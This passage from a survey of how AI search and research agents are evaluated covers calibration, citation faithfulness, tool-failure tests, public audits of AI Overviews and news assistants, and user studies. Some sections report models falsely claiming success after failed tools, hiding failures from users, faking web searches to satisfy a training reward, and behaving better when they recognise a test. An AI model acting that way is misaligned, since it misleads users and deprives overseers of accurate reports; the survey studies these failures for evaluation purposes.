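The method reduced calibration error by up to 58% in tests on five open models and three question sets. The largest reduction came on questions like those used to fit the formula.

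Yeh and colleagues also measure "faithfulness", but they use the word to mean agreement with the truth. They calculate how much readers' beliefs would have to change on learning whether the answer was right, then multiply that by how closely the readers had agreed. Lower scores are better. Wrong answers that sounded confident to nearly every reader averaged 2.93, while wrong answers that sounded fairly confident but divided readers averaged 0.49. A model that always repeats the same misprint is faithful by Yona's measure but unfaithful by this one.

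The correction works only on average. If two answers start with the same estimated confidence, the formula adjusts them equally, even if one comes from the council's page and the other from the Gazette's misprint.

### Confidence and the strength of the evidence

Suppose the search returns only the Gazette's article, and the system answers 1913 in all ten samples. The answer "It opened in 1913" gets a perfect score on Yona's measure, and the training scale adds "certain". This wording reflects how consistently the model answers, but not that its only evidence is one sentence in an anniversary article. An answer that named the Gazette as its only source would be much more informative.

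Testers can detect some of this weakness by repeating the search as well as regenerating the answer. If different searches return different pages, the answers will vary and the measured confidence will fall. This doesn't work when every search returns pages with the same bias.

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) examines that problem in deep research agents, which search in several rounds and write long cited reports. What an agent finds early affects its later queries, which documents it opens and when it stops, so it reads a selective sample. An agent that sees the Gazette's article first and then searches for "Fenwell footbridge 1913" will probably find more pages that repeat the error. It may then report that several real sources agree.

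The paper's correction predicts which conclusion each available document supports, then adjusts for how likely the agent was to select that document. On questions from systematic reviews, the corrected estimate was 9.2% closer to the average of all available documents than a plain average of those the agent had read. For runs of a public research agent, the improvement reached 60.1%. The average of all documents can still be wrong, since many pages may copy the same mistake.

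### Removing, altering and adding documents

To find out whether a page influenced an answer, testers change the documents and run the system again. For example, if a system answers "1931" and cites the council's page, testers can edit that page and check whether the answer changes.

| Change | Sign that the page mattered | Why the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the council's page | The answer changes | Another page may give 1931, so the answer can stay the same even if the model had used the council's |
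| Alter its date to 1941 | The answer becomes 1941 | The model may keep 1931 because it has good reason to doubt the new date |
| Add an irrelevant page that contains "1931" | The citation stays with the council | The model may cite the new page because it does contain the date |

In 750 of the 1,000 tasks in *ToolFailBench* (2026), a tool returns an altered result that contradicts what the model is likely to remember, so the answer shows whether the model followed the tool's result or its own memory.

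Wallat and colleagues pasted phrases from Command R+'s answers into other documents. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random document, 57% when it was a relevant one, and 55% when the model had originally cited it for a different statement. But a model might well cite a document of this last kind again without any planted text, and the study had no comparison runs to show how often.

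In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, five passages per question and required one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from a cited sentence in the model's answer to the end of a passage that the sentence had not cited, and ran the model again.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model repeated its answer but cited that summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

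Adding the words moved the citation to the altered passage for about 13% of sentences on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set of web questions. These rates are well below the other study's 57%, but the two studies used different models, phrases and counting rules, so the difference is not evidence of progress.

For passages that the answer already cited elsewhere, counting any citation of the altered passage gave rates of 79% to 90%. These rates don't show that the added words caused the citations. Without the added words the rate was 100%, because the researchers had chosen passages that the answer cited. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, the added words raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

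Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited its sources more faithfully than the original model, and one was three points worse on the web questions. The test would probably have detected a change of seven points or more. The result is unsurprising, because nothing in the main reward depends on which passage the agent cites. But the agents could not search during the test, and they might behave differently with pages they had chosen themselves.

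Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading of the moved citations. The model was instructed to answer only from the passages, and after the change, the words are in the passage it cites. This defence is weak in the Joker case, since the added fragment doesn't name the role, but stronger when the added words contain the whole claim. The researchers did not check by hand how often each reading applied. A cartoon summary that ends with half a sentence about Heath Ledger is also an odd document, so a model's response to it may not be typical.

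Random variation is another problem when testers compare two runs of a system. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, saved real search sessions by an agent built on GPT-5.4 and regenerated only the final answers. In a sample of these sessions, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed on a second run with the same input. A tester who changed a page and ran each version once could mistake this variation for an effect of the change.

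The same study found that a page's presentation affects how often it is cited. The researchers chose pairs of pages that supported the same fact and made two versions of one page in each pair, one in continuous prose and one with headings and lists. The version with headings and lists received 0.5 more citations per answer on average, although both versions were meant to have the same content. The number of times an answer cites a page is therefore a poor guide to how much the page contributed to it.

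*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) looks for the components in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that control whether it writes a citation, then manipulates them to produce citations or suppress unwarranted ones. This method could avoid the problem of strange documents, but it requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for commercial search systems.

### Reasoning in search agents

Many search agents write out their reasoning between searches, which gives testers more to check. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, scored agents on whether each search follows from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search uses the results, and whether the final answer follows from the last piece of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the reasoning used the results. The table shows the scores of four agents on questions from real Google searches.

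| Agent | Correct answers | Reasoning uses the results |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 48.0% | 0.69 |
| Search-R1, "format" version | 48.8% | 0.24 |
| ReSearch | 39.6% | 0.71 |
| DeSA | 46.8% | 0.26 |

The two versions of Search-R1 were almost equally accurate but had very different scores for using the search results, so accuracy does not indicate how well the written reasoning fits the evidence. On questions that require several facts, the first version's score on this measure fell to 0.56.

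These scores compare pieces of text, and no one changed a document to see whether the answer would change. An agent could summarise a page accurately and still answer from memory, or use a page without writing anything about it. The "format" version's answers almost never appeared in the reasoning just before them (0.03), so it may have written very little reasoning at all.

The score also depends on the automatic check used. The standard Search-R1 scored 0.81 for the link between its reasoning and its answer when the check searched the reasoning for the answer's words, but 0.58 when the check used an entailment model to test whether the reasoning implied the answer.

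Xu and colleagues then trained an agent with rewards for these links. It scored around 14% higher than Search-R1 on its use of results and around 7.7% higher on the link from reasoning to answer, and it also answered more questions correctly. Some of the gain on the links may be circular, because the rewards used the same criteria as the scores, but this problem doesn't affect the gain in accuracy.

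### Is a citation added afterwards a fault?

Wallat and colleagues consider a citation that a system adds after writing to be unfaithful by design, because it can't reflect how the system produced the statement. They think a model that answers from memory should cite itself or give no citation. Google's AI Overviews add their links after composing the text, so by their standard the links are unfaithful even when the linked pages fully support the text.

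That standard is too strict for readers who only want to confirm the year. A historian who remembers a date may look up a reference before publishing it, and people don't generally consider the footnote dishonest.

A citation added after the answer is written is misleading if its wording misdescribes how the system got the answer. "I checked four sources, and all give 1931" is a false report if the system wrote the date from memory and then collected four pages to match. Even "According to the council" suggests that the date came from the council's page.

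The greater danger is a one-sided search. If a system writes "1913" and then searches for a page containing "1913", it will find the Gazette's article and stop, even if the council's page is the next result. The citation supports the sentence, but the search was unlikely to expose the mistake. A system that searched for the bridge's opening date, and would revise its sentence if the results contradicted it, would be checking its answer. Testers can distinguish the two kinds of search by putting a credible contradictory page among the results and seeing whether the sentence changes.

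### Failed searches and broken tools

Logs make claims about what a model did easier to check than claims about what influenced its answer. Researchers can also make a search or another tool fail on purpose and check whether the answer mentions the failure.

In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 requests, each with a visible record of a failed step. The failures included pages the model could not retrieve, missing attachments, refused permissions and out-of-date data. People then checked the answers for false claims of success, such as "I verified the page" after a browser timeout. With an ordinary system prompt, 22.8% of answers made such a claim, and 28.3% contained details the model could not have known.

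These averages depend heavily on how the user asked. In a fifth of the requests, the user demanded a choice between options, and in another fifth the user pressed the model to conceal the failure. Among the first three models tested, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the false success rate was 85% when the user demanded a choice and close to zero when the request was neutral, was urgent or mentioned an expected answer. The overall rate for these models was 28.5%, which implies a rate of up to about 57% when the user pressed for concealment. The topics also differed between the groups of requests, so wording may not fully explain the differences in rates.

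Instructing models to disclose failures reduced the rate of false success across all six models to 9.3%. A form with separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action reduced it to 0.8%. The tool fails in every benchmark task, so the results don't show whether the form also makes models report failures that never happened.

Models do worse when nothing indicates that a tool has failed. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to look up values such as an account balance, using a tool that always returned unusable output. They labelled an answer dishonest if it gave a value without a warning or invented a reason for withholding one. When the prompt told the model to rely on the tool's output, 14.1% of answers overall were dishonest.

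| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| An error message | 0% |
| A response cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| A success message with no data | 8.1% |
| A response without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| Outdated information | 18.6% |
| A garbled value | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |

The highest figures overstate the danger to users because they count answers that only repeated unusable content as fabrications. One example is "The current balance is #Zx!!", which users would not mistake for a real balance. A success message with no data is closer to a search that finds nothing, and about one in twelve answers in that case was dishonest. Requiring the model to state in its first line whether retrieval had succeeded cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.9%.

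*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents that worked with files, databases and a local web server. After a tool failed, the agents could retry or find another route to the answer. Of 2,100 runs with four models, 17.3% ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. The rate was 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4, 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.9% for the small Llama-3.1-8B.

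Partial results were the most hazardous, with a rate of 38.3%. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows" when the true total was $48,750. Agents rarely questioned incomplete or corrupted data, and in 91% of these runs they repeated the affected call at most once. A search system could make the same mistake with a page that only partly loads.

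Not all these answers dishonestly overstate the evidence. An agent that receives half a table with no warning may be mistaken, although it claims more than it checked when it writes "across all rows". The 15.3% rate after a refused permission is more worrying because the agent had seen the refusal, though some of those answers may be honest errors made after trying another method.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tests 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and mismatched sources. It checks whether agents hide a failure and do something else without reporting it, such as using a different source from the one the user named.

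Developers run similar tests before releasing models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists honesty rates for Mythos Preview of 84.8% on requests for a capability it lacked and 93.8% on requests with missing context. The best earlier Claude models had scored 61.8% and 80.8%. It adds that earlier models often invented both a tool call and its result, while Mythos Preview stated that it had no such tool.

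OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking lists a test called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", for a deceptive behaviour the company had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. That model used its browser as a calculator and then behaved as if it had searched. OpenAI traced the behaviour to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. A record that the model had opened its browser would not have exposed this, so testers also have to check how the model used it.

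### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would with a user. OpenAI has written that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, and its system card for GPT-6 Astra discusses how this limits the evaluations it reports.

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes tests for covert behaviour in 24 settings. In one, the model takes measurements with a tool and reports them to an auditor, so researchers can compare the report with the readings. Across all the settings, GPT-5 acted covertly in 2.46% of cases and OpenAI's earlier o3 in 5.12%. Apollo Research initially treated a correlation between GPT-5's awareness of being tested and its honest behaviour as evidence of causation, but later withdrew that conclusion.

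Some of the experiments on search and tools are probably easy to recognise as tests, such as those with a bank balance of "#Zx!!" or a cartoon summary with a stray phrase at the end. Repeated sampling of ordinary questions is much less conspicuous, because each request looks like normal use. Tests built from real conversations should also be harder to recognise, and one such test revealed that GPT-5.1 was using the browser as a calculator.

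## Audits of AI search systems in public use

Auditors put questions to a public product and check the answers any user would get, without access to the model or its logs. People judged the answers in the 2023 Stanford audit of Bing Chat and three competitors, but most later audits use automatic judges.

### Google AI Overviews in spring 2026

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 Google searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, for *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Each day they collected the searches trending in the United States in 19 categories and entered them from a server in Virginia, using a browser with no history. Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of them (13.7%). The rate was 64.7% for searches worded as questions and 9.5% for the rest.

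The judge was Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI. It split each overview into single claims and compared each one with the text of all the pages the overview cited. This produced 98,020 labelled claims from 7,491 overviews.

| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states it directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
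| Vague | The pages support it only loosely | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. (a page gives this time for 2025) | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one page has 2023) | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the pages describe a flyby) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | AXS sells tickets for Coachella | 7.0% |

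Together, the last three labels cover the 11.0% of claims that the cited pages do not support, which is the study's headline figure. The test is fairly lenient, because a claim passes if any page cited in the overview supports it, even if the link beside the sentence leads to a different page.

To validate Grok's labels, two people relabelled 100 of the claims, 20 for each label. They agreed closely (kappa 0.94), and their final labels matched Grok's on 98 claims. In both mismatches, Grok's label was too favorable.

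The weakest part of this check is its small sample of Clear labels. These labels cover 85% of all claims, but the sample included only 20 of them, and one was wrong. That claim may have deserved the label Vague, which also counts as supported. If it was unsupported, and one in 20 is typical, the overall rate of unsupported claims would be about 15% instead of 11%. The two people also worked from the references that Grok matched to each claim, so they were less likely to notice evidence that Grok missed.

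A separate check of 100 overviews tested the first step, splitting overviews into claims. Grok's lists of claims had few errors but left out 273 facts, about one in six, and the 11% rate doesn't cover omitted facts like these.

### Google's claims about its checks

Xu and colleagues quote a Google document that describes AI Overviews as "built to surface information that is backed up by top web results" and claims that they generally don't hallucinate in the way other language models might. Google designed them to appear where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* tells website owners how the company checks responses and links for accuracy, and what owners can do if an answer misattributes their content.

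Google could have real checks in place and still have an error rate of 11%. Auditors see only the overviews that Google shows, so they can't tell how many bad ones its systems held back. Xu and colleagues want Google to publish performance targets for each category and make independent audits easier.

The phrase "top web results" is easier to test. On average, 29.8% of the websites that an overview cited were not on the first page of results for the same search. Cited sites were more credible on average than first-page results, scoring 0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1 based on expert and public ratings. Much of the gap comes from social media and similar platforms, which supplied half of the first-page links but only 14% of the cited ones. The top three results alone were slightly more credible than the overviews' sources (0.753 against 0.736).

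Xu and colleagues conclude that source quality and support are largely independent, so citing better websites would not by itself fix unsupported claims. For example, science overviews cited the most credible sites on average (0.769, against 0.737 for health overviews), but health overviews had a higher share of supported claims (94.8% against 91.8%). Comparing two categories is weak evidence, though, and the credibility scale mostly rates whole websites, not the particular pages Google cited.

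### Longer questions about health

A second audit of the same product makes the health result less reassuring. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions between September 16 and 18, 2026. They took the questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic health conversations for which doctors wrote the marking criteria. Google showed an overview for 96.4% of them.

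HallOumi, an open model that checks statements against documents, found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements it could judge. On a sample of 100 statements, it was stricter than people, accepting 54% while they accepted 67%. Correcting for this gives an estimate that 56.7% of cited statements had support, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child's bumped head, and the AI overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

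About 43% of cited statements therefore lacked support, compared with 5% of claims in the earlier audit's health overviews. Correcting for HallOumi's strictness closes only a small part of that gap. The earlier audit had 74 health overviews and checked each claim against every page the overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues checked each statement against the pages attached to it. HealthBench questions were also much longer, averaging 44 words, while nearly two thirds of the trending searches had two or three. But the results were similar for HealthBench's shorter questions, so length can't explain the whole gap.

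This audit also used GPT-4.1 to mark the answers against the doctors' criteria. They earned 54% of the points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. For 2,065 questions, the doctors had listed specific false or harmful claims to avoid, and 22% of overviews made at least one.

The rank correlation between an overview's support and its combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, and overviews with no citations scored about as well as the others. Google's model may have answered largely from what it learned in training, even when the pages it linked to matched the text. The cited pages may also have been incomplete or out of date. Agnoli and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

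An earlier medical audit, SourceCheckup, appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues used language models to check the sources that seven models gave for 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of responses contained at least one such statement.

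### Citing pages that AI wrote

A cited page can support a statement even if a language model wrote the page. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, measured how often AI search systems cite AI-written pages. They entered 712 questions about politics, health and the environment into the public websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Real users had typed the questions into other AI systems in 2023 and 2025.

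The 2,848 answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 16% of these. Flagged pages made up 27.8% of the pages Copilot cited, 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's.

The 16% figure is probably too low. Pangram correctly classified 200 human texts and 200 AI-written ones, but it missed 31% of 105 recent articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If it misses 31% of AI-written pages everywhere and never flags human writing, the true share is about 23%. But some of the 105 articles may have had human authors, which would make the detector's actual miss rate lower. The share could also differ among pages the researchers couldn't read, which included PDFs and deleted pages.

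Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the AI-written pages were accurate, and many may be. Such pages can also make evidence look more independent than it is. Suppose a model writes a page about the Fenwell footbridge using the Gazette's article, and repeats its misprinted year, 1913. An answer that cites both pages for that year seems to have two sources, but the mistake in both comes from the same misprint.

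### DeepTRACE and deep research systems

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) turned complaints from an earlier user study into eight measures. For each answer, its software fills in two grids, with a row for every statement and a column for every listed source. The first shows which sources each statement cites. In the second, a language model marks which sources support each statement, whether or not the statement cites them.

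The paper's example answer has seven statements, six of them relevant to the question, and five sources. Four of its seven citations are accurate. The second grid has ten marks, one for each pair in which a source supports a statement.

citation accuracy = accurate citations / all citations = 4/7

citation thoroughness = accurate citations / all supporting pairs = 4/10

unsupported statements = relevant statements with no supporting source / relevant statements = 1/6

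source necessity = fewest sources needed to support every supported statement / listed sources = 3/5

An answer's thoroughness score falls for every supporting source it doesn't cite, even if one good citation would satisfy the reader. The other measures are the share of statements that are relevant, the share of listed sources that the text never cites and, for debate questions only, whether an answer is one-sided or overconfident. An answer is overconfident if it gives only one side and does so in the most confident language.

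The researchers asked nine search and deep research systems 303 questions and reported the results as of August 27, 2025. Specialists contributed 135 of the questions, and the other 168 were debate questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The table shows six of the systems.

| System | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | One-sided answers to debate questions |
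|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 80.1% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% |

GPT-5's deep research mode did best on all three measures, but GPT-5 was also the default judge, which may have raised the mode's scores. In 100 checks of support, the judge's labels had a correlation of only 0.62 with human labels.

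Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations, so a citation accuracy of 58% implies three or four accurate citations per report. Yet only about seven statements per report were relevant, and just 2.5% of the relevant statements had support from any source. Nearly all the accurate citations would therefore have to belong to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the paper's table but 40.3% in its text. The large gap between GPT-5's two modes is probably real, but the exact percentages need confirmation.

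### News answers judged by journalists

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, between May 24 and June 10, 2025. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

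The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, and a problem of some kind in 81%. They counted a factual problem, for example, as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. The table gives the share of answers with significant problems.

| Assistant | Any problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
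| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the worst sourcing but the fewest significant factual errors. An answer could be true and still have a sourcing problem, because giving no direct source counted as one. Without Gemini, about 34% of answers had a significant problem, considerably lower than the overall figure.

Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI systems gave them access for the test. This gave the journalists more chances to see how assistants treated familiar articles, but few ordinary users word their questions this way. The broadcasters also have a stake in how AI companies use their work. Their project teams reviewed every rating of a significant problem, which should have removed false alarms but would not have found problems that a journalist had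 missed.

The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The results therefore go out of date quickly, but people keep quoting them. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 45% figure in July 2026. The broadcasters had collected the answers more than a year earlier, when ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o.

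### An early test with excerpts

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the *Columbia Journalism Review* in March 2025, tested how well eight AI search tools could identify news articles from excerpts. Researchers at the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They gave each tool an excerpt from every article and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. Over 60% of the 1,600 responses were wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

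The task was to identify the source of a passage, not to answer a question, so these figures do not mean that 60% of ordinary answers were false. Ordinary search engines are good at this task because they can match the exact words, while an AI system may turn the passage into a query that omits them. A response with the right article and publisher but a bad link counted as partly incorrect. Some publishers blocked the tools' crawlers, and in those cases the researchers expected a tool to decline to answer.

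The comparison with Google was uneven too. The researchers used only excerpts for which Google listed the original article among its first three results, so Google could not fail. Its results show that the task was possible, but not how often Google would succeed on randomly chosen excerpts.

The test is still a useful record of how those tools handled failure. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages.

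### Why the headline rates differ

The audits count different things, as the table shows.

| Audit | Answers collected | Unit | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Claim | Grok 4.1 Fast | 11% unsupported |
| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026 | Cited statement | HallOumi, corrected | 43% unsupported |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Published 2026 | Cited page | Pangram | 16% AI-written |
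| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | August 2025 | Relevant statement | GPT-5 | 12.5% to 97.5% unsupported (six systems above) |
| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025 | Whole answer | Journalists | 45% with a significant problem |
| SourceCheckup | Published 2025 | Whole answer | Language models | 50% to 90% not fully supported |
| Tow Center | February 2025 | Identification of an article | Researchers | Over 60% wrong |

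The unit makes a large difference. If 11% of claims fail independently, the chance that an answer with ten claims has at least one failure is

1 − 0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.69

A system in which 11% of claims are unsupported can have at least one unsupported claim in 69% of its answers, if each answer contains ten claims and the errors are independent. AI Overviews average about 13 claims, which would raise the second figure to about 78%. The actual figure was 58%, because unsupported claims cluster in certain overviews. In 205 overviews, fewer than half of the claims were supported, while 3,141 overviews had no unsupported claims.

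Xu and colleagues cite SourceCheckup's range of 50% to 90% as a share of statements, but it is a share of whole responses. The SourceCheckup figure that can be compared with their 11% is 30% of statements, for GPT-4o with web search.

Strictness matters as well. The labels in the AI Overviews study can produce any of these rates:

| What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% of claims |
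| As above, or the cited pages disagree | 4.1% of claims |
| As above, or no cited page mentions the claim | 11.0% of claims |
| As above, or the support is only vague | 15.4% of claims |
| The overview has at least one unsupported claim | 58% of overviews |

The choice of questions can have as large an effect. Oumi's HallOumi accepted 67% of statements in the company's earlier evaluation of AI Overviews, but only 47% on the health questions. In the broadcasters' study, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

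Auditors also have to decide how to treat pages they cannot read. The AI Overviews study did not collect social media pages, so it counted a claim as unsupported if only a YouTube video supported it. About 60% of the unsupported claims examined were in overviews that cited at least one social media page. If the missing pages supported all of those claims, which is an extreme assumption, the overall rate of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. That is the lower limit after allowing for this source of error. Paywalls mattered less, affecting under 1% of pages.

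Narayanan Venkit and colleagues dropped the roughly 15% of sources that their software could not open, so a statement that depended on one of those sources could look unsupported. Agnoli and colleagues instead excluded a statement if one of the pages it cited was unreadable and the others did not support it.

Pages can also change after the system answers but before researchers check them. Only 48% of claims in the AI Overviews study's climate category were supported, mostly because many of the searches in it were about the weather. Google gave the current temperature, but the researchers read the weather page hours or days later, when it showed a different one, so the overview may have been right when it appeared.

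### The audits by retrieval standards

None of these audits used a random sample of what people ask. The AI Overviews study used real trending searches, but half of them were about sport. HealthBench was built to test chatbots, and the broadcasters chose popular questions that many of them had covered in published articles. The 2,709 news answers also cover only 30 questions, fewer than the 50 topics of a standard TREC collection. Adding journalists or languages cannot make up for having so few questions. The search companies could draw a representative sample from their logs, which outsiders do not have.

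TREC's assessors read the same documents that the systems searched. An auditor of the live web can come close to this by saving each cited page when the answer appears. The delay in the AI Overviews study shows what happens when pages aren't saved right away. Other researchers can also use saved pages to repeat the judgments with a different judge. Several of these teams have published their data.

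Audits need repeated runs because public systems often change their answers. Xu and colleagues compared 17,867 pairs of results for searches that trended on more than one date. In 96% of pairs, Google either showed an overview both times or showed none either time. But when it showed one both times, the text was identical in only 0.06% of those pairs, and the average overlap between the two sets of links was 0.16, or about two shared links if each overview has eight.

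The overall share of supported claims was much steadier, changing only from 89.0% to 89.1% when every distinct search had equal weight. An audit can therefore estimate an average well even though nobody can reproduce a particular answer. The Tow Center ran each excerpt once and warned that the same prompts would probably produce different responses if run again.

The audits did little to check the accuracy of their judges. The AI Overviews study, DeepTRACE and the health audit each compared their automatic judge's support labels with human labels on only 100 cases. For the health audit, this leaves so much uncertainty that the true rate of support could plausibly be below half or above two thirds, even though more than 12,000 statements were judged. The broadcasters briefed their journalists carefully, but their published method doesn't include a second, independent rating of the same answers,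 so readers can't tell how much the 45% depends on who did the rating.

The most serious gap is the lack of a baseline, because an error rate for AI answers doesn't show whether users would have learned more from ordinary search results. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes one direct comparison. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. Thirty questions built on false claims don't show how well these systems handle everyday searches, but the result shows that an AI system can make errors and still do better than a search engine.

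The health audit compared sources instead of answers. On four of six measures of page quality, the top five ordinary results scored slightly higher than the pages that the overviews cited. In the AI Overviews study, the top five results were also very slightly more credible than the cited pages. None of the audits had people write cited answers to the same questions. The 11% failure rate on Grok's test would look much less alarming if claims by journalists or Wikipedia editors failed as often.

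### What only audits can show

Only an audit tests the whole product, including the parts that a company doesn't describe. A benchmark of the underlying model doesn't test the search index, instructions and filters that the website may add. Allaham and Diakopoulos used the public websites because earlier research had found that these sites give different responses from the versions offered to programmers.

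Audits can also measure which searches a system answers. In spring 2026, Google showed AI overviews for 7.5% of politics searches and 26.6% of health searches. Benchmarks with a fixed set of documents can't detect dead links, a growing share of AI-written sources or a change in behaviour after an update.

Outside auditors usually can't find the cause of an error because they don't control the web pages that Google or Perplexity retrieves. But a publisher, such as a broadcaster, could correct or reword one of its own articles, wait for the search index to update, and check whether the answers that cite it change. It would need many runs before and after the edit, since most of the links in an answer may change from one day to the next anyway.

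## Studies of how users respond to citations and hedges

Auditors can count the unsupported claims in AI answers, but the harm those claims do depends on how readers respond. A reader who opens a link and finds that the page doesn't support the sentence loses only a little time, but one who takes the link as proof may act on a false claim. Researchers studying ranked lists had already faced a similar question about whether a system with better test-collection scores helps its users.

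### Do better scores help searchers?

*Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* (Hersh, Turpin and colleagues, 2000) compared a basic formula for weighting search words with a version of a newer one, Okapi. On old TREC topics, Okapi had raised average precision by 81%. Twelve librarians and 12 graduate students then used both formulas to search on six new topics. They had 20 minutes per topic to find as many different answers as they could, such as countries that import Cuban sugar. They found 39% of the known answers with Okapi and 33% with the basic formula. The difference was not statistically significant, and all of it came from the Cuban sugar topic.

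This is weak evidence that better scores don't help people. On the six new topics, Okapi's average precision was only 17.6% higher than the basic formula's, and searchers' results were 18.2% better. Because the two gains are almost equal, the data are about as consistent with searchers benefiting fully as with their not benefiting at all. Results on single topics give more reason to doubt that better scores help. On the topic of countries with declining birth rates, Okapi's average precision was four times as high, yet searchers did no better with it.

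Turpin and Scholer (2006), in *User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks*, ran a larger test, with 30 people and 50 topics. They built lists of results whose average precision ranged from 55% to 95%. People did not find one relevant document significantly faster with better lists, and the quality of the list was only weakly related to how many relevant documents they found in five minutes.

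Other studies did find a benefit. Allan, Carterette and Lewis (2005), in *When Will Information Retrieval Be “Good Enough”?*, had 33 people look for answers in lists that mixed a real system's output with passages known to be correct. People with better lists worked faster and made fewer errors, but across a wide middle range of list quality, improving the list made no significant difference. Even with very accurate lists, people thought they had finished after finding, on average, only 60% of the answers.

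In 2008, Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues found a clearer link in *The Good and the Bad System*. They chose the best and worst of three search engines separately for each of 56 topics, because an engine that is better on average can be worse on a particular topic. The better engines had an average precision of 0.20, compared with 0.05 for the worse ones. In seven minutes per topic, 56 students saved an average of 3.4 relevant documents with the better engine and 2.2 with the worse one. On the 14 topics where the engines differed least, the number of relevant documents saved did not differ significantly.

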